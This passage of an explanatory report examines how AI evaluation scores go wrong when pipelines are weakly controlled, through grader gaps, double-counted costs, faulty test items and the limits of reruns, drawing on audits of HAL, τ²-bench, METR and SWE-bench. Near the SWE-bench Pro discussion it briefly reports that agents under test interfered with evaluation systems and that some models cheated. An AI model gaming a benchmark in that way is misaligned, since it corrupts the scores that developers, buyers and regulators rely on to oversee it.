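# Reporting AI evaluation scores when the data handling behind them is weakly controlled

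## How an evaluation score is produced and how control over it can fail

An AI evaluation measures what an AI model can do, or how it behaves, by giving it a set of tasks. Reports usually give the result as one number, such as "81% correct". A benchmark is a reusable set of such tasks, and each question or problem in it is a test item. Some benchmarks consist of questions with fixed answers. Others test agents, which are models that work in a loop, use tools such as a web browser and choose their own next step. An episode is one attempt by a model or agent at one task, together with the record of its actions and results. Safety evaluations use the same methods to test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network, or whether its safeguards work.

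A program called a harness runs the test items on the model, collects the outputs and computes the score. A grader, which can be a few lines of code, a person or a second language model, marks each output right or wrong. Automatic grading has become central to how organizations compare AI systems, according to *Best Practice*, a 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The evaluation pipeline is all the steps that turn test items and outputs into a reported score. A step can fail while the score still looks normal, and an organization that keeps poor track of its data may have no way of telling.

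### One test item, from dataset to average

A computer security evaluation might include the multiple-choice question "Which port does encrypted web traffic use by default?" The dataset holds the question, four options (A: 21, B: 80, C: 443, D: 3389) and the correct answer, C. The harness creates the prompt by pasting the question into a template with an instruction such as "reply with one letter". It sends the prompt to the model along with settings that cap the length of the reply and determine where it stops. Code then searches the model's reply for an answer. The grader compares the result with C and records a 1 or a 0, and the harness averages the marks over all the questions.

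Any of these steps can go wrong without a crash. Suppose the model replies, "A browser uses port 443 for this, so the answer is C." Code that takes the first option letter it meets will return A, and a correct reply earns a zero. Real benchmarks have this fault. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found it in one called SECURE, where it hurt a model that wrote explanations instead of single letters. They express the whole sequence as a formula:

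S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The formula reads from the inside out. D is the dataset, including its answer key. P is the prompt specification, which consists of the template, the instructions and any worked examples. I is inference, in which the model m produces its reply under particular settings for length, randomness and stopping. E covers extraction and scoring. A is the aggregation rule that turns the marks into S, the reported score. The model is only one part of this process, so a change to any other part can change S even when the model stays the same.

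Aggregation is mostly division, but somebody has to decide what to divide by. On one task in the CTI-Bench benchmark, Google's model Gemma-4 gave only two replies in 1,000 that the software could parse, and both were correct. The benchmark's code excluded the unparseable replies and reported a score of 100%, whereas dividing by all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%.

The formula fits question-and-answer tests best. An agent's behavior can determine whether it is graded at all. In TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the grader runs only after an episode formally ends. For that to happen, the agent must use a closing tool or a simulated customer must send a stop signal. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that one agent often ended the conversation in a way that triggered neither. The harness recorded those episodes as zeros, the same score as a failed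 attempt.

### What counts as a control

A control is a procedure that prevents an error in the pipeline or detects it before anyone reports the score. An evaluation team can use both types of control described in *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US body that regulates company auditors. Preventive controls stop errors from occurring, and detective controls find errors that have already occurred.

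Pinning the exact release of the harness, the grader and the dataset is a preventive control, because it stops a routine update from changing the marking halfway through a comparison. Reconciling counts is a detective control. The number of test items sent out should equal the number graded plus the number that failed or never reached the grader, and someone has to explain any difference. Liu proposes a simple version of this check, which is to publish the graded fraction (the share of episodes that reached the grader) next to each score.

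If evaluators keep their logs, a second person can recompute the score from the raw outputs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep the full inputs and outputs, including those of any model used as a judge. Evaluators should also record the model version, the settings and the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the code. Each run needs a tag stating its purpose, because otherwise a debugging run can be mistaken for the final run and end up in the results.

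Pipelines also change quickly, and somebody has to approve the changes. In *Position*, Gilda and Gilda (2026) report that they revised the output format of their harness for comparing AI agents 13 times in five weeks. They warn that without version labels, an analysis script will silently compare scores from incompatible set-ups. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Internal Control Standards* require managers in federal agencies to document how they identify and respond to risks from significant changes. For an evaluation team, the equivalent would be to have a second person approve each change to the grader and to record how the change affected old scores.

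A person who needs a particular result will look for bugs when the score is disappointing and may stop looking once they get the score they want. This is a good reason to separate the people who run a test from the people who announce its result. GAO lists such separation of duties as one way to reduce risks like fraud and improper payments.

Most of these controls depend on provenance, the record of where each piece of data came from and what changed it. TAU-bench shows how easily a pipeline can lose it. The grader works out the correct end state by replaying the reference actions through the same software the agent used, and that software appends them to the agent's list of actions. Unless each entry is labeled with its origin, a later reader will credit the agent with steps the grader took. Provenance is often poor for settings too. Berriche and colleagues could not reproduce 44 of 72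 pipeline settings from documentation alone.

A pipeline is weakly controlled when its controls are missing, untested or known to fail, whether or not anyone has found an error in its scores. Similarly, under PCAOB rules an auditor must test a control directly and cannot infer that it works from having found no errors. An evaluation team could test a control by planting a fault, for instance by feeding the harness fifty blank replies and checking whether the count triggers an alarm.

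Gilda and Gilda's experience suggests that such tests are worth the trouble. Because of a mismatch between two parts of their harness, written in different programming languages, the harness recorded every script failure as a success. Their unit tests, integration tests and output inspections all missed the bug, which they found only through a forensic search of the database.

### Four questions that readers confuse

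People often treat an answer to one of four questions about an evaluation score as an answer to the others. The questions are whether the score is wrong, whether the pipeline could have caught such an error, how large the sampling error is, and whether the test measures the intended ability.

Here, a number is wrong when the pipeline did not follow its own rules, for example because the grader skipped episodes or the extraction code misread a clear answer. Sampling error, by contrast, arises because a test contains a limited number of items, and a different selection would have given a somewhat different score. For n independent items and a share p of correct answers, the standard error is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n). A score of 80% on 500 questions therefore has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 3.5 points either way. Statisticians at NIST, the US standards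 agency, have applied more elaborate statistical models to results from 22 language models to measure this uncertainty more precisely.

All of these methods assume the marks are valid, so they cannot detect meaningless ones. Berriche and colleagues found an extreme case in the SecEval benchmark. It limited replies to five tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but the service hosting OpenAI's GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The extraction code then picked stray option letters out of the error messages. A few matched the answer key by chance, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. SecEval has 2,189 questions, so the formula above gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.1% to 0.5%. The same model scored 81.4% when the limit was raised to 16 tokens.

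Whether a test measures the intended ability depends largely on the choice of items. In four of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks, more than 95% of the questions asked for knowledge and hardly any for analysis. Such a test would reveal little about a model's analytical skill even if the harness worked perfectly. Berriche and colleagues distinguish this problem, which researchers call construct validity, from the reliability of the pipeline, and fixing one does not fix the other.

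That leaves the correctness of the number and the strength of the controls, which can combine in four ways.

| | Strong controls | Weak controls |
|---|---|---|
| **Right number** | Readers have grounds to rely on the score. | The score is right, but nobody can show that it is. |
| **Wrong number** | An error got past working controls, which reduce the risk without removing it. | The error stands until someone recomputes the score. |

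Control over a pipeline can be weak even when the pipeline produces the right score. People find this case the hardest to accept because nothing has gone wrong yet. Auditors accept it readily: under PCAOB rules, a company's controls can have a serious failing even when its accounts are sound. The TAU-bench results on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of AI agents, include a nearly right score and a badly wrong one from the same pipeline. The pipeline graded 98% of the episodes of an agent called Tool-Calling and 51% of those of an agent called Generalist. When Liu graded the missing episodes, Tool-Calling's score barely changed and Generalist's rose. The leaderboard did not report the fraction of episodes graded, which would have helped readers tell the two cases apart.

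Good evidence that data handling was controlled is also scarcer than evidence that it failed. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined nine HAL configurations for three routes by which benchmark answers could reach a model: its training data, a search during the test, and a leak through the pipeline. They counted a route as closed only if complete evidence showed that it was, and coded gaps in the evidence as unknown. None of the 27 routes (three per configuration) met that standard. They confirmed leaks in four configurations and found none in one. In the other four, they could neither confirm nor rule out a leak, so the lack of a confirmed leak there is not good evidence that there was none. These labels involve judgment (the two coders agreed on 77% of their initial entries), and an open route does not prove that any score is inflated.

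### Why a plausible score is weak evidence

Most people check a score by asking whether it looks reasonable. This range check catches only errors that push the number out of the expected range. As Liu writes, "a score carries no trace of how it was made". An average of ones and zeros always lies between 0 and 1, even if earlier steps went wrong. A zero for an episode that the grader never saw looks the same as a zero for an episode that the agent failed, and a few hundred ungraded episodes recorded as zeros produce the score of a mediocre agent.

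Checking whether a score falls in the expected range can catch some errors. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to begin with small runs, confirm that results are broadly in the expected range, and investigate large discrepancies with scores that developers have published. Someone who expected GPT-5.4 to do well would have questioned a score of 0.3% at once. But the check depends on an accurate expectation, and new models are interesting because nobody knows how they will perform. The check also misses errors that move a score closer to what the evaluator expects, since only errors that move it further away attract scrutiny.

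How likely a score that passes its checks is to be wrong depends heavily on how many errors the checks catch. Let e be the share of scores that contain a serious error, and d the chance that the checks catch such an error. If the checks never raise a false alarm, the probability that a score which passes is still seriously wrong is e(1 − d)/(1 − ed). Suppose, for illustration, that one score in five has a serious error. If the checks catch nine errors in ten, a score that passes has about a 2% chance of being seriously wrong. If they catch one in ten, the chance is about 18%, close to the 20% before any checking. Checking only that a score looks plausible gives a d close to zero for errors that leave the score within the expected range.

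A further problem with safety evaluations is that a broken pipeline often produces a reassuring result, because failed requests, blank replies and ungraded episodes tend to be scored as zero. A developer has good reason to investigate a low score on a math test, but may not investigate one on a test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, where a low score is the hoped-for result. The bias can run the other way, as it did in Gilda and Gilda's harness, so an evaluator needs to know what score the software records when something breaks.

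### Who relies on scores, and how much support they need

Buyers use scores to choose between products. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* names business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. Developers use scores to help decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Regulators have also begun to rely on them, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets requirements for the validity and reproducibility of model evaluations.

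How much support a score needs depends on what an error would change. For example, a developer might plan to add safeguards if a model succeeds in at least 20 of 100 attempts at a set of hacking tasks. The grader records 5 successes but never saw 10 of the attempts. Even if all 10 were successes, the total would be 15, so the decision stands. If the grader had instead recorded 18 successes and missed the same 10 attempts, the true total could be anywhere from 18 to 28, and the developer couldn't tell whether the model had reached the threshold. Running more attempts would reduce the sampling error, but if the grader kept missing one in ten, the range of possible success rates would still be 10 percentage points wide.

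A marketing figure seldom matters this much. If a vendor advertises 85% and the truth is 82%, few buyers would choose differently, and a buyer with doubts can try the product on its own work before paying. Nobody can safely check a dangerous-capability score that way, because the event that would expose the error is the one the evaluation was supposed to help prevent.

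## Case reports of plausible scores that proved wrong

In 2026, evaluators and outside researchers reported a series of errors in scores that had looked normal when published. Liu finished the most detailed report in November. It is an audit of two public leaderboards, HAL and the one for τ²-bench, a newer benchmark from the makers of TAU-bench.

HAL publishes encrypted archives of its runs together with the script that decrypts them. Liu recomputed figures from those records, without running any agents or calling any models, and checked the results with a second, independently written program. The audit found three errors in HAL that nobody could have seen from the published numbers. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built HAL to run nine agent benchmarks in one standard way and to compare agents on cost as well as accuracy, as they describe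 in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*.

### A cost column that counted some calls twice

An agent's code usually calls a wrapper library, which in turn calls the client program of the company that hosts the model. HAL's logging tool often recorded both calls, one nested inside the other, with the same reply and token count in each record. The code behind the cost column added up the tokens in every record, so it counted these calls twice, although HAL had paid for each only once.

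Of the 134 runs with logs, 70 had a reported cost exactly twice the true cost, and 46 had the correct cost. Whether the cost was doubled depended on the agent HAL was running and the company hosting the model. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the reported cost was correct for all ten runs of one agent but about double the true cost for most runs of the other two.

HAL's results table for *TAU-bench Airline*, the part of TAU-bench in which agents change flight reservations, gave the cost of one run of Claude Opus 4.1 as $149.98. Liu puts it at $74.99. Costs in that table range from $0.31 to $180.49, so either figure would seem plausible to a reader.

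HAL doubled only some of the costs, so an agent could look like poor value just because its calls passed through an extra layer. If it had doubled every cost, readers could still have compared one agent with another. Kapoor and colleagues on HAL's team removed the duplicate records before analyzing the transcripts for their paper, but nobody made the same change to the cost column.

### An agent that often went ungraded

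The second error concerns the two agents from the previous section: Tool-Calling, which was written for TAU-bench, and Generalist, which HAL uses across benchmarks. HAL ran nine models with both agents. On the 41 airline tasks (out of 50) whose reference solution reads or changes the reservation database, Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower than Tool-Calling. A reader could easily conclude that being all-purpose makes an agent much worse on a specialized test.

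The gap came from how Generalist ends a conversation. It works through its own loop of steps, sends the simulated customer one closing message and exits. If it had handed the customer over to a human employee along the way, the handover formally ended the episode and the grader ran. Otherwise the episode ended only if the customer answered the closing message with a stop signal, which it usually didn't. As a result, only 51% of Generalist's episodes reached the grader.

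Liu regraded the missing episodes by replaying the agent's actions in the version of the airline software that HAL had used and applying TAU-bench's scoring rule. Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which closed the 13-point gap.

One objection to the corrected figure is that most of Generalist's gain comes from those of the 41 tasks that only require the agent to look something up. On these tasks, the scoring rule passes any agent that leaves the database unchanged, including one that does nothing. Liu replies that the comparison is now fair because the same rule had already given Tool-Calling credit for the same behavior. That seems right, but it doesn't make 0.43 a good measure of skill. On the tasks that do require a change to the database, Generalist's accuracy rose by less, from 0.28 to 0.33. This increase comes from 23 episodes in which the agent had made the required change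 itself but HAL had recorded a failure.

The tie also holds only for the nine models taken together. Generalist scored below Tool-Calling with eight of them before the correction and still does with seven, though often by much less. With GPT-5, Generalist rose from 0.34 to 0.43, against 0.44 for Tool-Calling. With OpenAI's o3, it rose from 0.20 to 0.38 but stayed well below Tool-Calling's 0.49. Each score comes from at most 82 episodes and has a standard error of 0.05 or more, so the smaller gaps could easily be noise.

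The regrading is one person's work, but Liu checked the method against the recorded scores. Liu reran the grader on all 1,951 airline records that it had originally graded, including those of a third agent, and got the recorded score every time. The regrading had to replay only the agents' own actions, which was less exact. This replay matched the recorded score for 97% of Tool-Calling's graded episodes and 84% of Generalist's. Nearly all of the Generalist mismatches were episodes that HAL had passed and the replay failed, so the corrected figure is, if anything, too low.

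### Records that credited agents with the grader's actions

The third HAL error mixed the grader's replayed steps into the agent's list of actions. It affected the archives but not the accuracy scores. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, yet the record showed the complete reference solution.

Researchers study such archives to learn how agents behave, and some may train models on them. They would be learning partly from the answer key, especially in episodes where the agent did the least. Liu replayed the stored actions to check whether they led to the recorded score. They did in 70% of the records whose reference solution had at least two steps. After Liu removed the grader's actions, the figure rose to 92%.

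The grader's actions are hard to remove because they usually, but not always, come at the end of a record. When Generalist had handed a customer over to a human, the harness added its closing message after the grader had run, which left the grader's actions in the middle. Liu's first report, in September 2026, counted an episode as graded only if the reference solution came last, so it wrongly classed 73 Generalist episodes as ungraded. Liu posted a correction on November 2.

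### Regrading that cut scores by up to 82 points

When a benchmark's maintainers improve its grader, old scores are no longer comparable with new ones. τ²-bench has a command that regrades saved episodes under the current code, so the models don't have to be rerun. Liu tried it on public files and found that regrading can introduce new errors.

The worst case involved a set of telephone-support tasks. τ²-bench can run these in a "solo" mode, where one agent works without a simulated customer and also uses the customer's tools. The command identified saved files from solo mode by checking for one particular agent name. Four files came from a closely related solo agent with a different name, so the command treated them as ordinary conversations and rebuilt the test environment without the customer's tools. Every replayed call to one of those tools then failed. The command printed a warning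 each time but raised no error, and it graded an environment that had never received the changes. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one instance from 0.99 to 0.17. A comparable file with the expected agent name kept its original score, which is good evidence that the name check caused the drops.

Liu produced these scores by running the command and does not report that anyone had published them. The case therefore shows a fault in a tool people use to correct scores, but no one is known to have been misled by it. Someone who regraded a single file and did not remember the old result would have had little reason to doubt a score of 0.17.

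Even correct regrading can reorder a leaderboard. τ²-bench's maintainers announced a fix to the grading of their banking tasks, warned that old and new scores were not comparable, and published the results before and after. The fix moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. An earlier release changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks, and the maintainers listed the changes but gave no warning about comparability. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 older episodes, 77 results changed, some in each direction, and two models swapped places. The old and new scores are each correct under their own criteria, but a table that mixes them gives a wrong comparison.

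### What the maintainers corrected

Liu reported the HAL errors on September 3, 2026. On October 7, a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three on its own archive and had added notes to the leaderboard, dated October 5. According to the notes, some costs are too high by amounts that vary between rows, the Generalist scores are a lower bound and should not be compared directly with Tool-Calling's, and anyone using the archives should first remove the reference actions.

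HAL has not recomputed the costs or replaced the Generalist scores, and the archives still contain the grader's actions. Anyone who copied a figure or downloaded the records before October will not see the notes. HAL's maintainers had archived its code in July, which helps explain why they added notes, but Liu's work shows that they could have published corrected scores from records they already held. A volunteer had written a fix for τ²-bench's name check, but by November 3 the benchmark's maintainers had neither adopted it nor answered Liu's report.

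HAL's team had responded more firmly to an earlier problem that it found itself. In December 2025 it removed all results for a third agent, Few-Shot, because the examples in that agent's instructions included tasks from the test. Regrading could not have made those scores valid, since the agent had been given part of the test in advance.

The HAL findings are strong for a one-author audit because the people with the most to lose from them confirmed them. The τ²-bench findings have no such confirmation. Liu's regrading of HAL also left out the simulated customer, so it tested only what the agent did to the database and whether its replies contained the required information. The audit covers only two leaderboards, which is a small sample.

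### A hidden verdict and a curve that was too flat

The errors at HAL arose where separately written pieces of software met. Gilda and Gilda found a similar problem in their own harness, which recorded script failures as successes because a default value in one half of the program hid the verdict computed by the other half. They do not report how long the bug lasted or which results it inflated, so the case shows how a pipeline can fail but gives little evidence of how much such failures matter. Their scores also kept stopping at 90.5% of the best known result because the model under test kept choosing the same component for its solutions, although this had looked like a fault in the harness.

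METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, made a mistake at the last step of its pipeline, where marks become a headline figure. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR gives each model about 230 tasks, most of them several times over, and fits a curve to the results:

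p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time an expert needs for a task and p is the model's predicted chance of success. The time horizon is h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR intended to choose the values of h and β that best fit the results. But its code also subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of β, as METR explained in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Statisticians use such penalties, called regularization, to stop a curve from following noise too closely. This penalty made every curve a little too flat.

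A flatter curve inflates the time horizon of a strong model. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks. If β is 1, the curve falls to 50% at nine hours. If the penalty pushes β down to 0.9 and the curve still has to pass through 90% at one hour, it falls to 50% at about eleven and a half hours. The time horizon is then over a quarter longer, even though the model's performance hasn't improved.

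METR fixed the code on March 3, 2026, and the 50% time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 had been published for 11 days. The figures in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had been public since late January. In its account, METR doesn't say when the mistake entered the code or who noticed it.

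A 20% error is small compared with the other uncertainty in these figures. The confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, and METR found that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' time horizons by up to 35%. But choosing among reasonable curves is a matter of judgment, whereas the penalty was an error because the code departed from METR's own method. The confidence intervals could not have revealed this error, because METR calculates them by drawing new samples of tasks and attempts and refitting the curve, and the same faulty code processed every sample. The penalty also tended to lower the time horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which would have made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

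### Faulty test items

A harness can grade every episode as designed and still fail correct work because the answer key or the tests are wrong. The TAU-bench airline tasks have this problem too. HAL's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks and leaves out the others for faults such as wrong passenger details in the answer key, or a key that requires the agent to cancel a flight when the airline's policy forbids it. Liu took the scoring rules as given, so the corrected Generalist score still reflects any such faults.

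Audits have found bad test items in some of the best-known benchmarks. In SWE-bench, a model must fix a reported problem in real software, and the fix is graded by running tests the model cannot see. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to remove bad items. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original benchmark, and the best 500 became the new benchmark.

That review missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a re-examination of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the problem description. In one example, the tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, but the description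 never mentions that name, so a working fix that uses a different name will fail.

In total, 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no model could pass them on merit, a model could score at most about 84% through skill alone, and the best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, and that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. A score near 81% therefore looked reasonable even though faulty tests had lowered it and leaked answers had raised it. Leaked answers affect what a score measures more than whether the grader marked correctly, but they made the faulty tests harder to notice, because some models passed those tests.

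OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 to be broken. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. The gap between these counts shows how much judgment is involved in calling a task faulty. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither would have found faults in the other 445.

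Some of the faults in SWE-bench Pro make scores too high. The engineers decided that the main problem with 9.4% of the tasks was tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of the whole set by someone outside OpenAI, who judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The auditor had raised this with the benchmark's maintainers, who did not reply. Agents under test have also interfered with evaluation systems in 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models cheated.

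Epoch AI, the research institute that runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by experts, handled a similar discovery differently. On May 11, 2026, it posted a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review with AI tools had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it would publish corrected scores after human review. A month later it released a second version. The changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deletions, together 42% of the original set. Epoch kept the first version available, so anyone can still trace an old score to the problems behind it. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a secondhand summary of Epoch's posts, scores rose and the ranking of models stayed broadly the same.

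Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, changed 28 tasks in May 2026. The release notes (Terminal-Bench, 2026) credit users with reporting many of the faults and the AI company Z.AI with work that contributed to 11 of the fixes. Several tasks that no agent had solved turned out to be solvable.

### Who finds errors, and why the cases give no error rate

The table compares how long the faulty figures or items had been in use and what became of them.

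| Case | Who found the error | How long it had stood | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL costs and Generalist scores | Liu, an outsider | About a year | HAL added notes and kept the numbers |
| HAL Few-Shot results | HAL's own team | Not known | HAL withdrew them |
| τ²-bench regrading command | Liu | Not known | A volunteer's fix was still waiting in November |
| Failures recorded as successes | Gilda and Gilda, who built the harness | Not reported | Not reported |
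| METR time horizons | Not reported | From 11 days for the newest model to at least a month for others | METR corrected them |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, which created it | 18 months | OpenAI stopped reporting scores |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI and an independent auditor | Five months after OpenAI recommended it | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, which runs it | 12 to 16 months, going by the completion dates on the wiki systems-analysis.ru | Epoch corrected it and kept the old version |
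| Terminal-Bench | Users and AI companies | Not reported | Its makers corrected it |

Most of the corrections raised scores, but people looked for errors mainly where models had failed, so this doesn't show that evaluation errors usually make models look worse than they are. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, covered only problems that o3 often got wrong, so it was more likely to find tests that reject correct answers than tests that accept wrong ones. Companies also have much more reason to report a faulty task when their models do badly on it than when their models pass it too easily.

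These cases are also not enough to estimate how common such errors are. Liu expects that many more exist, which is reasonable because other interactive benchmarks also grade an episode only when it ends, other leaderboards also log calls through several layers, and few people recompute the results. But this is an inference from how pipelines work, and nobody has tested it on a random sample of leaderboards. People are also more likely to write up an audit that finds a problem than one that doesn't.

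Almost all of these cases come from organizations that published their records or chose to announce their own mistakes. HAL looks bad here partly because it released enough data for an outsider to check its work. If a company publishes a score but keeps the logs private, outsiders can't find this kind of error, and an employee who finds one may not be free to say so. Readers can therefore infer very little from the absence of reported errors at such a company.

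Calculating an error rate from a count of reported errors requires knowing what share of all errors people report. Suppose people have reported errors in 10 of 1,000 published scores. If they report half of all errors, 2% of the scores are wrong, but if they report only one in fifty, 50% are wrong.

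## What reproduction checks can and cannot establish

A reader who doubts a score can repeat part of the work behind it and compare the results. The quickest check is to add up the marks again, and the most thorough is to rebuild the evaluation from its description. Every check relies on some part of the original pipeline and repeats any errors in that part.

| Check | What it needs | Cost | Errors it can catch | Errors it repeats |
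|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recomputing the total** | The mark for every attempt and the rule for combining them | Almost nothing | Wrong denominators, double counting, missing items | Every wrong mark |
| **Regrading saved outputs** | Full outputs, answer key and grader; for agents, also the software they acted on | Little with a code grader, more with a model or a person | Misread answers, skipped episodes | Cut-off replies, faulty prompts, a wrong answer key |
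| **Rerunning with the same code** | Code, settings, library versions and access to the same model | A full set of model calls | Passing failures, unrecorded settings, a hand-picked best run | Faults in the code and the test items |
| **Rebuilding independently** | A written specification, the test items and the model | Skilled labor plus a full run | Coding errors, gaps in the specification | Faults in the specification and the test items |

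### Starting from the marks or the saved outputs

Recomputing a total takes little more than a spreadsheet and would expose a wrong denominator like the one behind CTI-Bench's 100%. But the person checking should write the calculation from the published description rather than reuse the original code. Rerunning METR's code on the same marks, for example, would have repeated its faulty penalty.

The description also has to be exact. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The same total prediction error for Llama-2-7B gives a perplexity of 5.47 if the code divides it by the number of tokens and 8.79 if it divides by the number of words.

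Regrading goes a step further back, to the model's output. Liu corrected the Generalist agent's score this way. For an agent, the saved text isn't enough, because grading may depend on what the agent did to a database. The checker then has to rebuild the software the agent acted on, and τ²-bench's regrading command went wrong at this step. Regrading also can't recover answers the model never gave, so even a perfect grader would have found none in SecEval's error messages.

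### Running the model again

Rerunning evaluations can be expensive. Batzner and colleagues maintain a database of about 230,000 results, each for one model on one benchmark. They estimate that reproducing one result would cost about 2 cents with a cheap model, and $1.60 with an expensive model and a second model as grader. Reproducing all of them would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, though they consider the lower figure unrealistic. Agents cost more to evaluate because they make many model calls per task. On CocoaBench, a benchmark for general-purpose digital agents, evaluating a single agent cost between $111 and $342.

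For that money, a rerun can expose a score that depended on a network outage, on a setting nobody wrote down, or on someone picking the best of several attempts. It can't expose a consistent fault in the code, because the second run goes through the same code. Two runs of a faulty pipeline give the scores

S₁ = T + b + e₁ and S₂ = T + b + e₂

where T is the average score that a sound pipeline would give, b is the error caused by the fault, and e₁ and e₂ are chance variation. The difference between the two scores is e₁ − e₂. The fault cancels out, however large it is.

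A rerun of HAL's Generalist agent, for example, would again have left about half of the episodes ungraded and produced a score close to the original. More reruns would have brought the average even closer to that score, making the wrong score look better supported.

Rebuilding a harness independently can expose a fault in the original, because a second programmer is unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. But when the two versions disagree, the difference alone doesn't show which is right. Two harnesses gave Meta's LLaMA 65B scores of 63.7% and 48.8% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. Batzner and colleagues keep both as valid results, each labeled with its harness. Rebuilding the harness also doesn't fix bad test items, so a new harness for SWE-bench Verified would still apply the same faulty tests.

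### Three models compared item by item

Batzner and colleagues also tested how closely a rerun reproduces published results. They ran three small, publicly downloadable models from 2023 (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on 14 benchmarks from HELM, Stanford University's harness and public collection of results. They then converted HELM's records and their own into the common format that their project promotes, and compared the scores item by item.

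Items were matched using a hash of the exact prompt and the first correct answer. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes at all. Two marks counted as agreeing if they differed by no more than one billionth. The items matched in 39 of the 42 comparisons, and the causes of the larger discrepancies had little to do with the models' abilities.

The three comparisons that failed were all on Entity-Matching, a benchmark in which the model decides whether two shop listings describe the same product. HELM draws 1,000 pairs of listings from a table, using a fixed random seed so that everyone gets the same pairs. But a newer version of pandas, a common Python library for handling tables, put the rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different pairs. None of the prompts matched, even though all 1,000 item numbers did. Batzner and colleagues confirmed the cause by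 running HELM with the old and new libraries, which reproduced the two selections. Anyone who had compared only totals, or matched items by number, could have missed that the two runs had no questions in common.

The largest gap among the matched items was for Pythia on a test of logical reasoning. HELM's records held empty replies, all marked zero, while the rerun had real replies and a low but nonzero score. HELM had apparently reached Pythia through a hosting company, Together AI, and the rerun used a local copy. Each of the hosted model's replies began with a line break, which HELM's settings treated as the end of the reply, so the software cut the text that followed and graded an empty string. Regrading the trimmed replies would have produced zeros again. The explanation came from lower-level files in which HELM had kept the original text.

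On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the marks agreed about 92% of the time for all three models. Some disagreement was inevitable because, under HELM's settings for this test, the model chooses its words partly at random. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because HELM's records had one reply per question and the rerun had five. Smaller disagreements remained on other benchmarks, mostly for Pythia, and Batzner and colleagues couldn't determine their cause.

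Two runs can give the same marks on 92% of items even when the model is almost always wrong. If a model has probability p of getting an item right, two independent runs give that item the same mark with probability p² + (1 − p)². When p is 4% on every item, this comes to about 92%, almost entirely because both runs are wrong. Matching marks also don't mean matching answers, since an empty reply and a wrong one both score zero.

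### Models that change or disappear

Pythia is well suited to a rerun because its weights (the numbers that make up the model) are public. Most leading models are available only through the servers of a company, which can update the model, alter the software around it or withdraw it. Some hosted models have a date in their names that identifies the version, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, but others, such as gemini-2.5-pro, do not. Even a dated name doesn't specify how the company serves the model, which can matter, as the Pythia case shows.

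If a rerun of a hosted model gives a different score, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the first score was wrong or the model has changed. After a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can rerun or rebuild the evaluation on it. Recomputing and regrading are still possible, but only if the evaluator saved the marks and outputs, so saved outputs may be the only lasting evidence for a hosted model's score.

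### How close is close enough

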